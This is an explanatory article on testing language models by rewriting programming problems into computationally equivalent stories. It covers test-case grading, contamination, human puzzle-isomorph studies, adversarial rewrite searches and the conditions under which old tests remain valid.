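# Rewriting a Problem Without Changing Its Computation: A Test of Abstraction in Language Models

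## The idea of the test and where it comes from

One way to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is to rewrite a problem without changing the computation needed to solve it. A tester takes an algorithmic problem that a model can already solve, describes it in unfamiliar terms and checks whether the model still solves it. Researchers also train models on such rewrites, hoping the models will get better at recognizing a known problem under a new description.

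For example, a common exercise in introductory algorithms courses is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list of whole numbers. Suppose a shopkeeper records each day's profit or loss and wants to know the most money made over any run of consecutive days. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer to both problems is 5, because the last three entries add up to 5 and no other run has a larger sum. Any program that solves the exercise also solves the shopkeeper's problem, so the same test file can be used to grade both.

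The plain exercise is the *kernel problem*, and the shopkeeper's version is a *rewrite* of it. The *rewriter* is the person, template or model that produces the rewrite, and the *solver* is the model that answers. The two versions are *computationally equivalent*, meaning roughly that a program is correct for one exactly when it is correct for the other.

Suppose a solver gets the exercise right and the shopkeeper's problem wrong. Since both require the same computation, the solver may not have worked out the structure of the exercise, and may instead have recalled a stored solution when it read the familiar phrase "largest sum of consecutive numbers". A solver that gets the shopkeeper's problem right may have recovered the list problem from the story, a skill that computer scientists call *abstraction*.

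Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of this second inference in *AR²*. They trained one model to write story versions of programming problems and another to solve them. They argue that the original test cases remain valid because the rewrites preserve equivalence, and that this ensures that improvements on the rewrites reflect "genuine gains in abstraction and reduction capabilities rather than superficial pattern matching". Equivalence, where it holds, makes the grades trustworthy. Whether the grades also show how the solver arrived at its programs is a separate question, and most of the research on rewriting bears on it.

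### Grading and training with test cases

A test case is a stored input paired with either the expected output or a small program that checks the output. An automatic judge runs the submitted program on every test case and accepts it only if it passes them all. The judge usually also limits time and memory. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) points out that a missing space in the output or a correct but slow algorithm is enough for a rejection.

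The shopkeeper's problem shows why speed matters. The obvious method adds up every possible run of days, which for 100,000 days means about five billion runs. A much faster method goes through the list once and keeps track of the largest total for a run ending on the current day. That total is either the current day's number alone or that number added to the largest total for a run ending the day before. For the list above, these totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, and the largest is the answer. A solver that interprets the story correctly might still fail the tests by writing the slow program.

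Models can produce a different program each time they answer, so researchers report a success rate. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test case. If a model writes n programs and c of them pass, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. When k = 1, this is c/n. Yeh and colleagues sample 128 programs per problem. If 32 pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is about 44%.

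High success rates on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, can mislead if a model's training data contains the benchmark's problems or solutions. This is called *contamination*. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that it may be getting worse, since growing training sets can expose models to more test items and larger models have more capacity to memorise them. A rewrite avoids part of this difficulty because its wording is probably new to the solver, although a solution to the kernel problem may well be in the training data.

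The same test cases can be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the reward can be calculated directly from the test results. Equivalence matters so much to the *AR²* method in practice because, if a rewrite accidentally changes the task, the reward trains the solver towards the wrong program.

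Such accidents are easy to imagine, because a small change to a story can change the computation a great deal. Suppose the shopkeeper asks whether the figures for some set of days, not necessarily consecutive, add up to exactly a given total. The old test cases no longer apply, because this is now the subset-sum problem. That problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Nobody knows a method for any NP-hard problem that is fast on all inputs.

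### The same puzzle in different stories

Psychologists made this kind of comparison with people decades before anyone made it with language models. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied puzzle *isomorphs*, puzzles whose positions and legal moves match one to one. They started with the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves three disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

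In the new versions, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes. In the "Monster Move" puzzles, the monsters pass globes to one another, and a monster holding a large globe may not receive a smaller one. In the "Monster Change" puzzles, each monster keeps its globe but changes its size, and a monster may not change its globe to the size of a larger monster's globe. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people in Hayes and Simon's experiments took about twice as long to solve the Change puzzles as the Move puzzles. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions and found that solution times differed by a ratio of up to 16 to 1, from less than two minutes to roughly 29. The original version, with disks and pegs, was the easiest.

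Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the story's large effect to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. To check a move in a Change puzzle, the player has to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another globe, while in a Move puzzle the sizes stay the same. The extra load kept people from planning even two moves ahead, and they spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no nearer to the goal. Once they had practised the rules enough, they finished in about a minute, at much the same speed in every version. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate a Change puzzle directly solved it in half the time of people working with pencil and paper, which probably fits this account.

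Not every change of story has such an effect. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, solution times did not measurably change. Stories hurt performance when they made each step harder to carry out. This explanation doesn't involve memorised answers, which is a reason for caution about the shopkeeper test, since a solver might do worse on a rewrite simply because it takes more work.

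### Having the solution and not noticing

Practice on one version of a problem helps less with another version than one might expect. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people trained on a Move puzzle and then attempted Change puzzles. The training made no difference on the first attempt, and a benefit appeared only by the third.

The best-known experiments on this point use a medical problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to have many weak rays converge on the tumour from different directions. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave some subjects a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large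 force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

The table shows how many people then proposed converging rays, including incomplete versions of the idea. The first three rows come from one experiment and the last two from another, in which subjects memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. The hint was only that a story they had read might help.

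| Story before the radiation problem | Hint | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 8% of 50 people |
| Fortress story, available to reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Similar story about a parade, available to reread | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story, memorised among others | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story, memorised among others | No | 20% of 15 |

The last two rows matter most. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, and with a hint nearly everyone could use it. Of the 15 people without a hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. The groups were small, but the gap was very large. Althea Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Distraction by the irrelevant stories may explain some of the gap. In a further experiment without them, 41% of 17 people found the solution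 before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end. Reviewing this work, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people make such connections unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look dissimilar on the surface.

The fortress story matches the radiation problem less closely than a rewritten program matches its original. Gick and Holyoak call the two problems "not perfectly isomorphic". The mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the target, and only the fortress story mentions that there are several ways in. No single test file could grade answers to both problems. Still, the experiments distinguish being able to use a solution from noticing that it applies, which a single score does not.

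### Early work on language models

By 2023 researchers were putting similar questions to models. Shirafuji and colleagues asked whether models interpret a programming problem or use superficial cues to retrieve the program for the most similar problem in their training data. They took 40 beginners' problems from Aizu Online Judge, a programming practice site, and first changed only the layout. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, averaged 30.9% correct programs with raw HTML and 39.9% with tidy Markdown. ChatGPT stayed between 88.6% and 90.1% across all five layouts.

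They then altered the text itself, testing only Codex. Replacing the variable names with long random strings cut the share of correct programs from 54.9% to 34.0%. Shuffling the names, so that H might stand for the width and W for the height, cut it from 52.0% to 32.8%. Replacing the names with neutral letters such as a, b and c cut it from 54.6% to 42.0%. Swapping ordinary words for synonyms, such as "output" for "print", made no significant difference.

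Shirafuji and colleagues conclude that Codex relied heavily on variable names. The best evidence is the result with neutral letters, since random strings are awkward to handle and shuffled names could mislead a human programmer too. But each comparison covered only nine or ten problems, and these models are long out of date. ChatGPT's steady performance is also hard to interpret. The researchers thought it quite possible that the problems had leaked into its training data, and a model that has memorised a problem thoroughly might recognise it in any form.

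Another of their tests changed the task itself, from checking whether some values were in ascending order to checking whether they were in descending order. Three of Codex's 20 programs still checked for ascending order.

Wu and colleagues built an evaluation on changes of this sort and call the changed versions counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under a set of background conditions w. Ordinary addition assumes base 10, so 27 + 15 is 42. In base 9 the same digits give 43, because 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same, but carrying now happens at nine instead of ten, so the answer changes. They made comparable changes across 11 tasks. For example, one uses a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and another uses chess with the knights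 and bishops swapped at the start.

A model might fail such a task because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier check for each one. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given number. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues infer that the models had some general ability but also relied on methods tied to the usual conditions. This inference depends on the altered tasks being about as hard as the originals, so they tried to keep the difficulty similar, for instance by choosing bases close to 10.

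A counterfactual task changes the rule, while a rewrite keeps the rule and changes the description, so a memorised solution can still work on a rewrite. A model that falls back on base-10 answers will get many base-9 sums wrong. But a solver that recognises the shopkeeper's problem and reproduces the textbook program from memory will pass every test, and it is disputed whether that should count as abstraction.

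## How rewrites are made

The further a rewrite departs from the original text, the less of that text a solver can recognise. A mild rewrite changes only variable names, while a drastic one moves the problem into another branch of mathematics or adds hints that point to the wrong method.

### From new names to false hints

If the list in the kernel problem is named `nums`, a rewriter can rename it `x` and change nothing else. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renames the variables of 1,051 advanced mathematics problems in four ways, including helpful names (populationDensity), strings of unrelated words (walnutVioletTerrace), and mathematical jargon for the wrong concept. A model proposes each name, and an ordinary program rejects any name already used in the problem.

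A paraphrase also changes the ordinary words. "The largest sum of consecutive numbers" might become "the greatest total of any unbroken stretch of entries". The shopkeeper's story goes further by giving the numbers a new setting, and many other settings would work. For example, the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 could record a hiker's changes in altitude. The question would then be the most altitude the hiker gains between one point on the trail and a later one, and the answer would still be 5.

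The rewriter can also replace the list with a graph. The solver is given a row of nodes, each labelled with a whole number and joined to the next by a line, and must find the connected group of nodes with the largest total. A connected group in a row can't skip a node, so the task is still to find the consecutive numbers with the largest total, but the wording suggests graph algorithms that the solver doesn't need.

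Yeh and colleagues give an example that their rewriter produced. The kernel problem is to count the contiguous sublists of a list that contain exactly k different numbers. The rewrite turns the list into a graph, with edges between neighbouring elements, and asks for the number of connected subgraphs with exactly k distinct nodes. Read literally, the two problems are not equivalent, although the paper presents them as if they were. For the list 1, 2, 1 and k = 2, three sublists qualify: the first two numbers, the last two, and the whole list. But only two connected subgraphs qualify if each position is a node, and only one if the two 1s share a node. A solver that followed the rewritten text exactly would therefore fail the original tests. The problems would have been equivalent if the rewrite had made each position a node, labelled it with its number, and asked for subgraphs with exactly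 k different labels.

Another edit hides the limits on the input. In programming contests, the solver uses the maximum input size to judge how fast its program has to be. The shopkeeper's problem could replace "at most 100,000 days" with a ledger of 250 pages that has room for 400 days on each page. The solver then has to multiply the two numbers before it can see that checking every run would take too long.

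The most aggressive edits mislead the reader about how hard the problem is. A rewriter could mention that the ledger contains about five billion possible runs and that the shopkeeper must find the best one. This is true, but it might suggest an elaborate search when one pass through the list is enough. A rewriter can do the opposite with the subset-sum version, in which the shopkeeper wants any set of days that adds up to an exact total. Emphasizing the order of the days can make this hard problem look like the easy one.

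Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, tried several of these edits and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate from 1 to 10 how well each preserved the original logic. Stories averaged 8.89, game-like challenges 8.01, changes of domain 7.07 and distracting constraints 3.82. A model's rating doesn't prove equivalence, but the low score for constraints is understandable. In one example, the added constraint is that the input is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. If any test input isn't a palindrome, the constraint is false and could lead the solver to write a program that fails.

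Some edits are meant to change the task. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) needed distractors for a code search benchmark, meaning descriptions that resembled a problem without matching it. They had a model make changes such as replacing "maximize" with "minimize" or arrays with trees. Moving a problem from lists to graphs can therefore preserve the computation or change it.

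### Templates with changing stories

A template is a fixed text with gaps for names and numbers. Wang and Xu (2026) use templates in *ALLOCBENCH* to test whether AI agents can identify when a reusable program is worth writing. Each session contains 60 number problems from eight families. For each problem, their generator takes a family, draws new numbers, picks a cover story at random and fills in the template. It can also calculate the correct answer, because it has the procedure for solving the problem. In one problem, 168 people stand in a circle and every sixth person drops out until one remains, and the correct answer is number 87.

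Another family repeats the rule X ← (aX + c) mod m, which multiplies the current number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after division by m. With a = 3, c = 4 and m = 11, a starting value of 5 becomes 8 and then 6. Wang and Xu put the rule in unrelated stories so that a solver has to recognise the operation rather than just match the text. The number could be the reading on a dial or the count of beads in a jar.

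The main advantage of a template is that a person can check it once and then produce as many problems from it as needed. But each template suits only the computations its author had in mind, and a solver that sees enough examples might learn the template itself. Fresh numbers also complicate comparisons, since one problem may be harder than another for reasons unrelated to the story.

The details of a rewrite also have to agree with each other. If a story names four merchants and the new input describes five, the story needs another merchant. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reuses story templates with new inputs and uses a model to update every name and count that depends on the input.

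Wang and Xu also tried the simplest kind of template, which swaps one set of nouns for another. In an abstract version of their test, a model watches coloured balls come out of a bag and may keep up to three colours. It earns a point for each ball of a colour it has kept, including later ones, so it does better to wait until a colour has come up more than once. After training on this game, a Qwen model made 6% of its choices the first time a colour appeared, down from 74%. The share stayed near zero when the balls became coins or arrows. When the items were number problems, the training made no measurable difference to this share, even though the sequence of types and the best strategy were the same. The result comes from only one model and one training run, but it suggests that changing the nouns can be a mild change.

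### One request to a model

With a language model as the rewriter, nobody has to write a template for each problem. Xue and colleagues took 342 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent problems, and had OpenAI's o1 model draft the rewrites from a single long prompt. The model receives the title, statement, starter code and test cases, and returns a new version of each. The prompt calls for five kinds of change:

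- new names for people and companies
- a new setting, such as a game tournament instead of stock trades
- new objects, such as products instead of books
- synonyms for verbs and adjectives
- new names for variables and functions.

The algorithm, difficulty, input format and limits have to stay the same.

The rule for test cases is stricter. The model must never change a test that contains only numbers. If a test contains words, the model may make the smallest change that fits the new story. For example, a test that counts two books, "novel" and "textbook", can become one that counts two tools, "hammer" and "wrench", and the answer is still 2.

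Leaving the numbers unchanged keeps the old expected outputs correct and removes the risk of the model miscopying a long list. It also restricts the story. If the rewriter replaced the shopkeeper's profits with museum visitor counts, the −5 in the list would make no sense. Tests with words are riskier because changing the words can change the answer. Swapping books for tools is harmless if the task is to count them, but not if the task is to find the longest word. "Textbook" would be the only correct answer before the change, while "hammer" and "wrench" would tie after it.

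Xue and colleagues had people check whether the rewrites were equivalent to the original problems. They also confirmed that programs that passed the original tests still passed the new ones. The second check can catch errors in the new tests but not in the rewritten story, because the old programs don't depend on the story.

Roh and colleagues show that when a rewrite changes the task but not the tests, correct programs can fail and incorrect ones can pass. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite 100 problems, with a separate short prompt for each kind of edit. One prompt told the model to reverse the task and update the examples to match. A problem about counting passengers over 60 became one about counting passengers aged 60 or under, but the tests still used the old answers. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models correctly returned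 1 and failed. Qwen2.5-Coder's program still counted passengers over 60, so it returned 2 and passed.

Splitting the work between several models may prevent some mistakes. In *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025), one agent proposes a setting. A second looks at the input types in a known solution and decides what each input should stand for. A third writes the statement, and a fourth checks that it is consistent with the original. The second step might catch the museum mistake, although the input types don't necessarily show that some of the numbers will be negative.

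The method assumes that a problem separates cleanly into an algorithmic part and a context that can change freely. *StoryCoder* (2026) uses the same kind of rewriting for the opposite purpose, turning coding problems into coherent stories to help the solver.

### Searching for a version that models fail

A rewriter given a single prompt gets no feedback on whether its result is hard to recognise. An adversarial search provides that feedback by testing each version on solvers and using their attempts to guide the next one. Yeh and colleagues also train the rewriter, and base part of its reward on the solver's failure. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) run a search without training any model. They call it AgentGAN, after generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other.

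P2NPCBench, a benchmark built with AgentGAN, has 12 problem families. Each family pairs an *NP-complete* problem, meaning an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, with a closely related problem that has a known fast method. One pair asks for a colouring of a graph's nodes in which no two neighbours share a colour. This is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two.

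Each search starts from a *seed*, which consists of a plain statement, a reference solver and a set of tests. Sayeedi and colleagues adapted the seeds from textbooks and public catalogues, and checked all 24 reference solvers by hand. The tests include small cases, edge cases and large inputs.

A panel of four fixed models then tries to solve the problem: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 Coder and GLM-5. The aim is to find the valid rewrite x that maximises

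Σ δ_j(x), summed over every model j in A,

where A is the set of panel models that solved the seed, and δ_j(x) is 1 if model j fails at least one test on x and 0 if it passes them all. If three of the four models solved the seed, the highest possible score is 3. A model that couldn't solve the plain version doesn't count, since the rewrite can't take credit for its failure.

After the first rewrite, each round goes as follows.

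1. The four models attempt the current version, and a judge runs their programs.
2. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the programs and reasoning of all four. It looks for one cue in the text that every successful model relied on.
3. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts new versions that remove this cue with as small an edit as possible. It knows the intended algorithm but may not name it. Its instructions also ban words such as "tree", "matching" and "cover".
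4. A validity gate rejects drafts that fail its checks on answers, format and clarity, and the best remaining draft becomes the next version.

The generator also receives a record of which strategies made a model fail in earlier rounds, which accidentally let a failing model succeed again, and which were unproductive. When the gate rejects a draft, another model criticises it and suggests repairs, but only the generator writes the text.

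The search retires a panel model once that model fails a version. Retired models still attempt later versions, but the generator concentrates on the models that remain. For example, if all four models solve the seed and GLM-5 fails the first rewrite, the next edit targets whatever helped the other three solve it. The search ends when it has retired every model or after ten rounds. About half of the total drop in accuracy came in the first three rounds and little came in the last three, so a longer search would probably not have lowered accuracy much further.

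A model is retired after failing any one version, so the search can end without finding a version that all four fail. On the final versions, the panel still solved 41.9% of the NP-complete problems and 70.7% of the easy ones. Sayeedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewrites may exploit weaknesses specific to these four models.

Sometimes the cue is the task itself. A solver may succeed on the shopkeeper's problem by identifying that the one-pass method works, and rewording the problem cannot change that. In such cases AgentGAN stops editing the text and searches for new test inputs on which the surviving programs disagree with the reference solver. Failures found this way result from harder tests rather than from rewording.

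### Eleven strategies

For each draft, the generator follows one of eleven strategies at a light, moderate or aggressive intensity. A light edit barely changes the surface, while an aggressive one rewrites the whole statement. At the two higher intensities, the generator can also combine two compatible strategies. If the search stalls after several rounds, the generator has to create a new strategy, which is then added to the library. The table illustrates the original eleven with the shopkeeper's problem.

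| Strategy | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Remove textbook wording | "Consecutive days" becomes "an unbroken stretch" |
| Change the scenario | Daily profits become changes in altitude |
| Describe structure without naming it | If the stretch includes two days, it includes every day between them |
| Make a hard problem look easy | The subset-sum version dwells on the order of the days |
| Make an easy problem look hard | The text mentions five billion possible runs |
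| State limits indirectly | The ledger has 250 pages of 400 days |
| Make every detail of the story matter | Only a remark about refunds reveals that a day's figure can be negative |
| Add true constraints that rule nothing out | The run may not be longer than the ledger |
| Make the task one step in a larger job | An accountant needs the total for a loan application |
| Put the question after the rules | The reader learns what to calculate only at the end |
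| Attack a shortcut seen in solvers' reasoning | If solvers react to the word "profit", the word disappears |

Several of these rewrites do more than remove recall cues. Making a hard problem look easy encourages the solver to choose a fast method that returns wrong answers, while making an easy problem look hard encourages a slow or needlessly complicated program. A solver may fail either version because it followed a false hint, even if it could have recovered the kernel problem from a neutral retelling. Harmless extra constraints and long workflows also give the solver more to read, and the finished statements average 378 words.

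A rewrite can also obscure the input format, which can make a solver fail even when it has identified the right algorithm. In one NP-complete problem, titled "Synthetic Metabolism Design", the task is to decide whether a network can connect certain points within a given cost. The first line of input contains four numbers, but the text mentions the fourth, the cost limit, in the middle of the story and doesn't label it as input. Gemma-3-27B wrote a program that expected three numbers and crashed on the first line. Even if it had read the input correctly, the program would have been too slow, since it tried every subset of 358 connections. Such misreadings caused about 27% of the crashes that Sayeedi and colleagues sampled on NP-complete problems.

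## When a rewrite is computationally equivalent

The old tests still work for the shopkeeper's problem because it takes the same lists of numbers as input and each list has the same answer. Some rewrites also change the numbers, so their tests have to change too.

### Two grades of equivalence

A computational problem consists of a set of valid inputs and, for each input, a set of correct outputs. Often there is only one correct output, but a problem that asks for a shortest route may have several.

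Two differently worded problems are *strictly equivalent* if they have the same valid inputs and the same correct outputs for each input. Any program that is correct for one is correct for the other, so a tester can reuse the test cases unchanged.

Two problems are *equivalent up to conversion* if two simple maps connect them. The map f turns a kernel input x into an input f(x) for the rewrite. The map g turns an output y for the rewrite back into an output g(x, y) for the kernel problem. Every valid input of the rewrite has to be f(x) for some x, and the maps have to satisfy this condition:

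y is correct for f(x) exactly when g(x, y) is correct for x.

Suppose the shopkeeper records net spending instead of profit and wants the smallest total over any run of consecutive days. The map f reverses the sign of every number, so 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 becomes −3, 5, −4, 1, −2. The smallest total is −5, from the last three days, and g reverses the sign again to give 5. A correct program for this version would fail the old test file unless the tester applied f to the stored inputs and g to the program's outputs.

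Both maps must take little computation compared with solving the problem. Otherwise f could compute the answer and include it in the new input, and the solver would only have to copy it.

Equivalence is a stronger condition than *reduction*, which uses a program for one problem to solve another and only has to work in one direction. For example, finding the largest number in a list reduces to sorting, because one can sort the list in ascending order and take the last number. But a program that finds the largest number doesn't sort the list. If a tester graded a sorting problem by checking only the last number, the unsorted output 5, 1, 9 would pass.

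Even reductions in both directions do not guarantee that a rewrite is computationally equivalent. Every NP-complete problem reduces to every other, but the converted inputs may be much larger than the originals and cover only a special subset of the new problem's inputs. A program could solve every converted input correctly and still fail on others.

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) defines a one-way equivalence between optimisation models, which state a goal and its constraints as formulas. One model is equivalent to another if a fast map turns every optimal solution of the first into an optimal solution of the second. The reverse need not hold, because modellers often add constraints that remove duplicate solutions. For instance, if two identical vans can swap routes, a modeller might require van 1 to take the longer one. This constraint is harmless when the aim is to find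 one good plan, but it would be a mistake in a rewrite, because a program that gives van 2 the longer route would be right for the kernel problem and wrong for the rewrite.

Rewriters can use both grades of equivalence within one problem set. Xue and colleagues rely on strict equivalence when they leave numerical tests unchanged, and on a conversion when they change "novel" to "hammer" in a test that contains words.

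### Inverting a problem without losing its solution

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) give clear examples of equivalence up to conversion in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*. For their dataset, EHOP, they wrote each instance of three NP-hard problems in textbook form and as three everyday stories. They also inverted all four versions, reversing the rule and changing the data to compensate. Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums, by contrast, change the rule without changing the data.

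In graph colouring, two nodes joined by an edge must have different colours, and the solver has to use as few colours as possible. In the inverted problem, two nodes that are *not* joined must have different colours. The map f therefore replaces the graph with its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. For example, if a graph has four nodes and the edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, its complement has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. In both versions, the pairs 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 must have different colours. The best colouring gives nodes 1 and 2 one colour and nodes 3 and 4 another. Because both versions allow the same colourings, g leaves the output as it is.

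In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver has to choose the items with the highest total value whose total weight is at most C. In the inverted problem, the solver has to choose the items with the *lowest* total value whose total weight is *at least* W − C, where W is the weight of all the items together.

This works because each choice of items to pack is also a choice of items to leave behind. If the packed items weigh at most C, the others weigh at least W − C. Since the total value is fixed, packing the most value means leaving the least. Suppose the weights are 3, 4 and 5, the values are 4, 5 and 6, and C is 7. The best knapsack holds the first two items, with a value of 9. In the inverted problem, the chosen items must weigh at least 12 − 7 = 5, and the best choice is the third item alone, with a value of 6. The map g swaps the chosen items for the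 rest. A test that stored only the value 9 would reject 6, the correct answer to the inverted problem.

In the travelling salesman problem, the solver looks for the shortest round trip through n cities. The inverted problem asks for the longest. Duchnowski and colleagues replace each distance d with m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s is a random whole number from 1 to n. Short distances become long ones, and adding s keeps them all above zero. Every round trip uses exactly n distances, so

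new length = n(m + s) − old length.

The longest trip under the new distances is therefore the shortest under the old ones. For example, suppose the three possible round trips through four cities have lengths 10, 14 and 18, the largest distance is 6 and s is 1. The new lengths are 28 minus the old ones, or 18, 14 and 10, so the trip that was shortest at 10 is now the longest at 18.

The argument depends on every trip having the same number of legs, so it would fail for the shortest route between two towns. Suppose the direct road is 2 miles long and a detour uses two 2-mile roads. With s = 1, every road has a new length of 1, so the longest route is now the detour.

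Duchnowski and colleagues argue that the inversions keep the difficulty equal. That is true for a program that searches every possibility, since each candidate in one version corresponds to a candidate in the other. But a solver that knows a method for the textbook version has to do extra work to adapt it to the inverted one.

### Assumptions behind reusing the tests

Even when two problems are equivalent in theory, the stored tests may misgrade solutions to one of them. The rewrite has to preserve the *input-output contract*, meaning the format, the limits on the input and the rules for breaking ties. For example, the kernel problem might allow 100,000 days while the shopkeeper's version mentions only 1,000. A computer can quickly add up the roughly 500,000 runs in 1,000 days, so the slow program solves the rewrite, but it will run out of time on the old tests. The time limit also has to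 match, because a correct program written for a ten-second limit can fail if the judge stops it after one second.

When ties give a problem several correct outputs, two correct solutions can return different answers. If the shopkeeper asks which days were best, the figures 2, −2, 2 have three best runs: the first day, the last day, and all three together. The tests need a checker that accepts any of these, or both statements need the same rule for choosing one. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports 17 cases where a review found that GPT-o4-mini was right and the dataset's label was wrong about whether two programs were equivalent. In 13 of them, the underlying problem had more than one valid solution.

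The prose must also have only one reasonable reading, and the shopkeeper's problem can have two. If every day brought a loss, say −3 and then −1, a reader might decide that the best run contains no days and answer 0, but the answer is −1 if the kernel problem requires at least one number. One of the EHOP knapsack stories depends on a similar detail. Customers each offer a price for a certain amount of lemonade, and the stand has a limited supply. The story matches the knapsack problem only if each customer takes the full amount or nothing. If customers would accept less, the problem would be much easier, because the seller could serve whoever pays most per litre first.

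Another assumption is that the reference solution is correct. For the training problems in *AR²*, Yeh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-o3 write both a test-input generator and a reference solution. They compiled the solution, ran it on the generated tests and discarded any problem where any step failed, which left 300 of 400. This catches programs that crash, but if GPT-o3 misunderstood a problem, the generator and the solution could share the mistake, and the tests might not reveal it.

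The risk is greater when a rewrite changes the numbers and needs a new answer. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked three earlier methods for rewriting mathematics problems. At least 96.5% of the rewrites were clear and complete, but only 87% to 95% of the answers were correct for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 80% to 87% for the harder MATH set. The most common fault was therefore a wrong answer key, which someone reading only the problem text would not notice.

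Finally, the tests must reject wrong programs. If every stored list contained only positive numbers, a program that added up the whole list would pass the shopkeeper's tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) measures this by running 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and counting how many of each the tests classify correctly. It also reports that CodeContests, an earlier dataset, contains many incorrect test cases, including some that stop programs from running properly.

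Adding tests can stop wrong programs from passing, but it can also make correct programs fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes extra tests for 257 problems. The new tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed on 120 problems and the share of supposedly correct programs that passed on 134. Some of the supposedly correct programs had bugs that the old tests had missed, while in other cases the new tests were invalid. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong programs and rejected only three that had previously counted as correct, and manual inspection supported the new verdicts.

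### A published example that changes the problem

The graph rewrite that Yeh and colleagues use to introduce their method shows how an assumption can fail unnoticed. Instead of counting sublists with exactly k different numbers, the solver has to count connected subgraphs in which "the number of distinct nodes" is exactly k. Each node "represents an element from the array", which could mean a position or a number.

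For the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3] and k = 2, the kernel answer is 7. The qualifying sublists are all four of length two, [1, 2, 1], [2, 1, 2], and [1, 2, 1, 2]. The answer to the rewrite depends on how one reads it.

| Reading of the rewrite | What the solver counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each position is a node | Pairs of neighbouring positions | 4 |
| Each different number is a node | Pairs of numbers that are neighbours somewhere in the list | 2 |
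| "Distinct nodes" means "distinct numbers" | Sublists with exactly two different numbers | 7 |

If each position is a node, which is the most natural reading, the graph is a row of five nodes. A connected subgraph with two nodes must be a pair of neighbours, so the answer is 4. If each distinct number is a node, the graph has only the nodes 1, 2 and 3, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Each edge gives one such subgraph, so the answer is 2. The rewrite gives 7 only if the reader replaces "nodes" with "numbers".

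Yeh and colleagues explain that connected subgraphs "correspond exactly to contiguous subarrays", which is true when the nodes are positions. The mistake is in what the solver has to count inside each subgraph.

The change also makes the problem trivial. A row of n nodes always has n − k + 1 connected groups of k nodes (if k is at most n), whatever numbers the nodes represent. A solver that follows the text literally therefore needs only the list's length. It will fail the original tests, while a solver that recognises a familiar exercise about sublists and ignores the exact wording will pass them.

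The other literal reading, in which each different number is a node, adds another ambiguity. Under it, the list 1, 2, 3, 1 gives a triangle. For k = 3, the kernel answer is 3, but the triangle has one qualifying subgraph if a subgraph must keep every edge between its nodes, and four if it may leave one out.

All the readings agree on any list without repeated numbers, so weak tests could miss the error. A careful reader would probably notice it in a worked example with repeats. The rewriter in *AR²* has to supply examples, formats and limits with each problem, but the published illustration omits them. The full version may have been clearer, though its description would still have specified the wrong count.

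### Models as judges

The easiest way to check a rewrite is to ask a model whether it is equivalent to the original. Yeh and colleagues use GPT-o3 for this and include the result in the rewriter's reward. If GPT-o3 checked the subgraph example, it missed the error.

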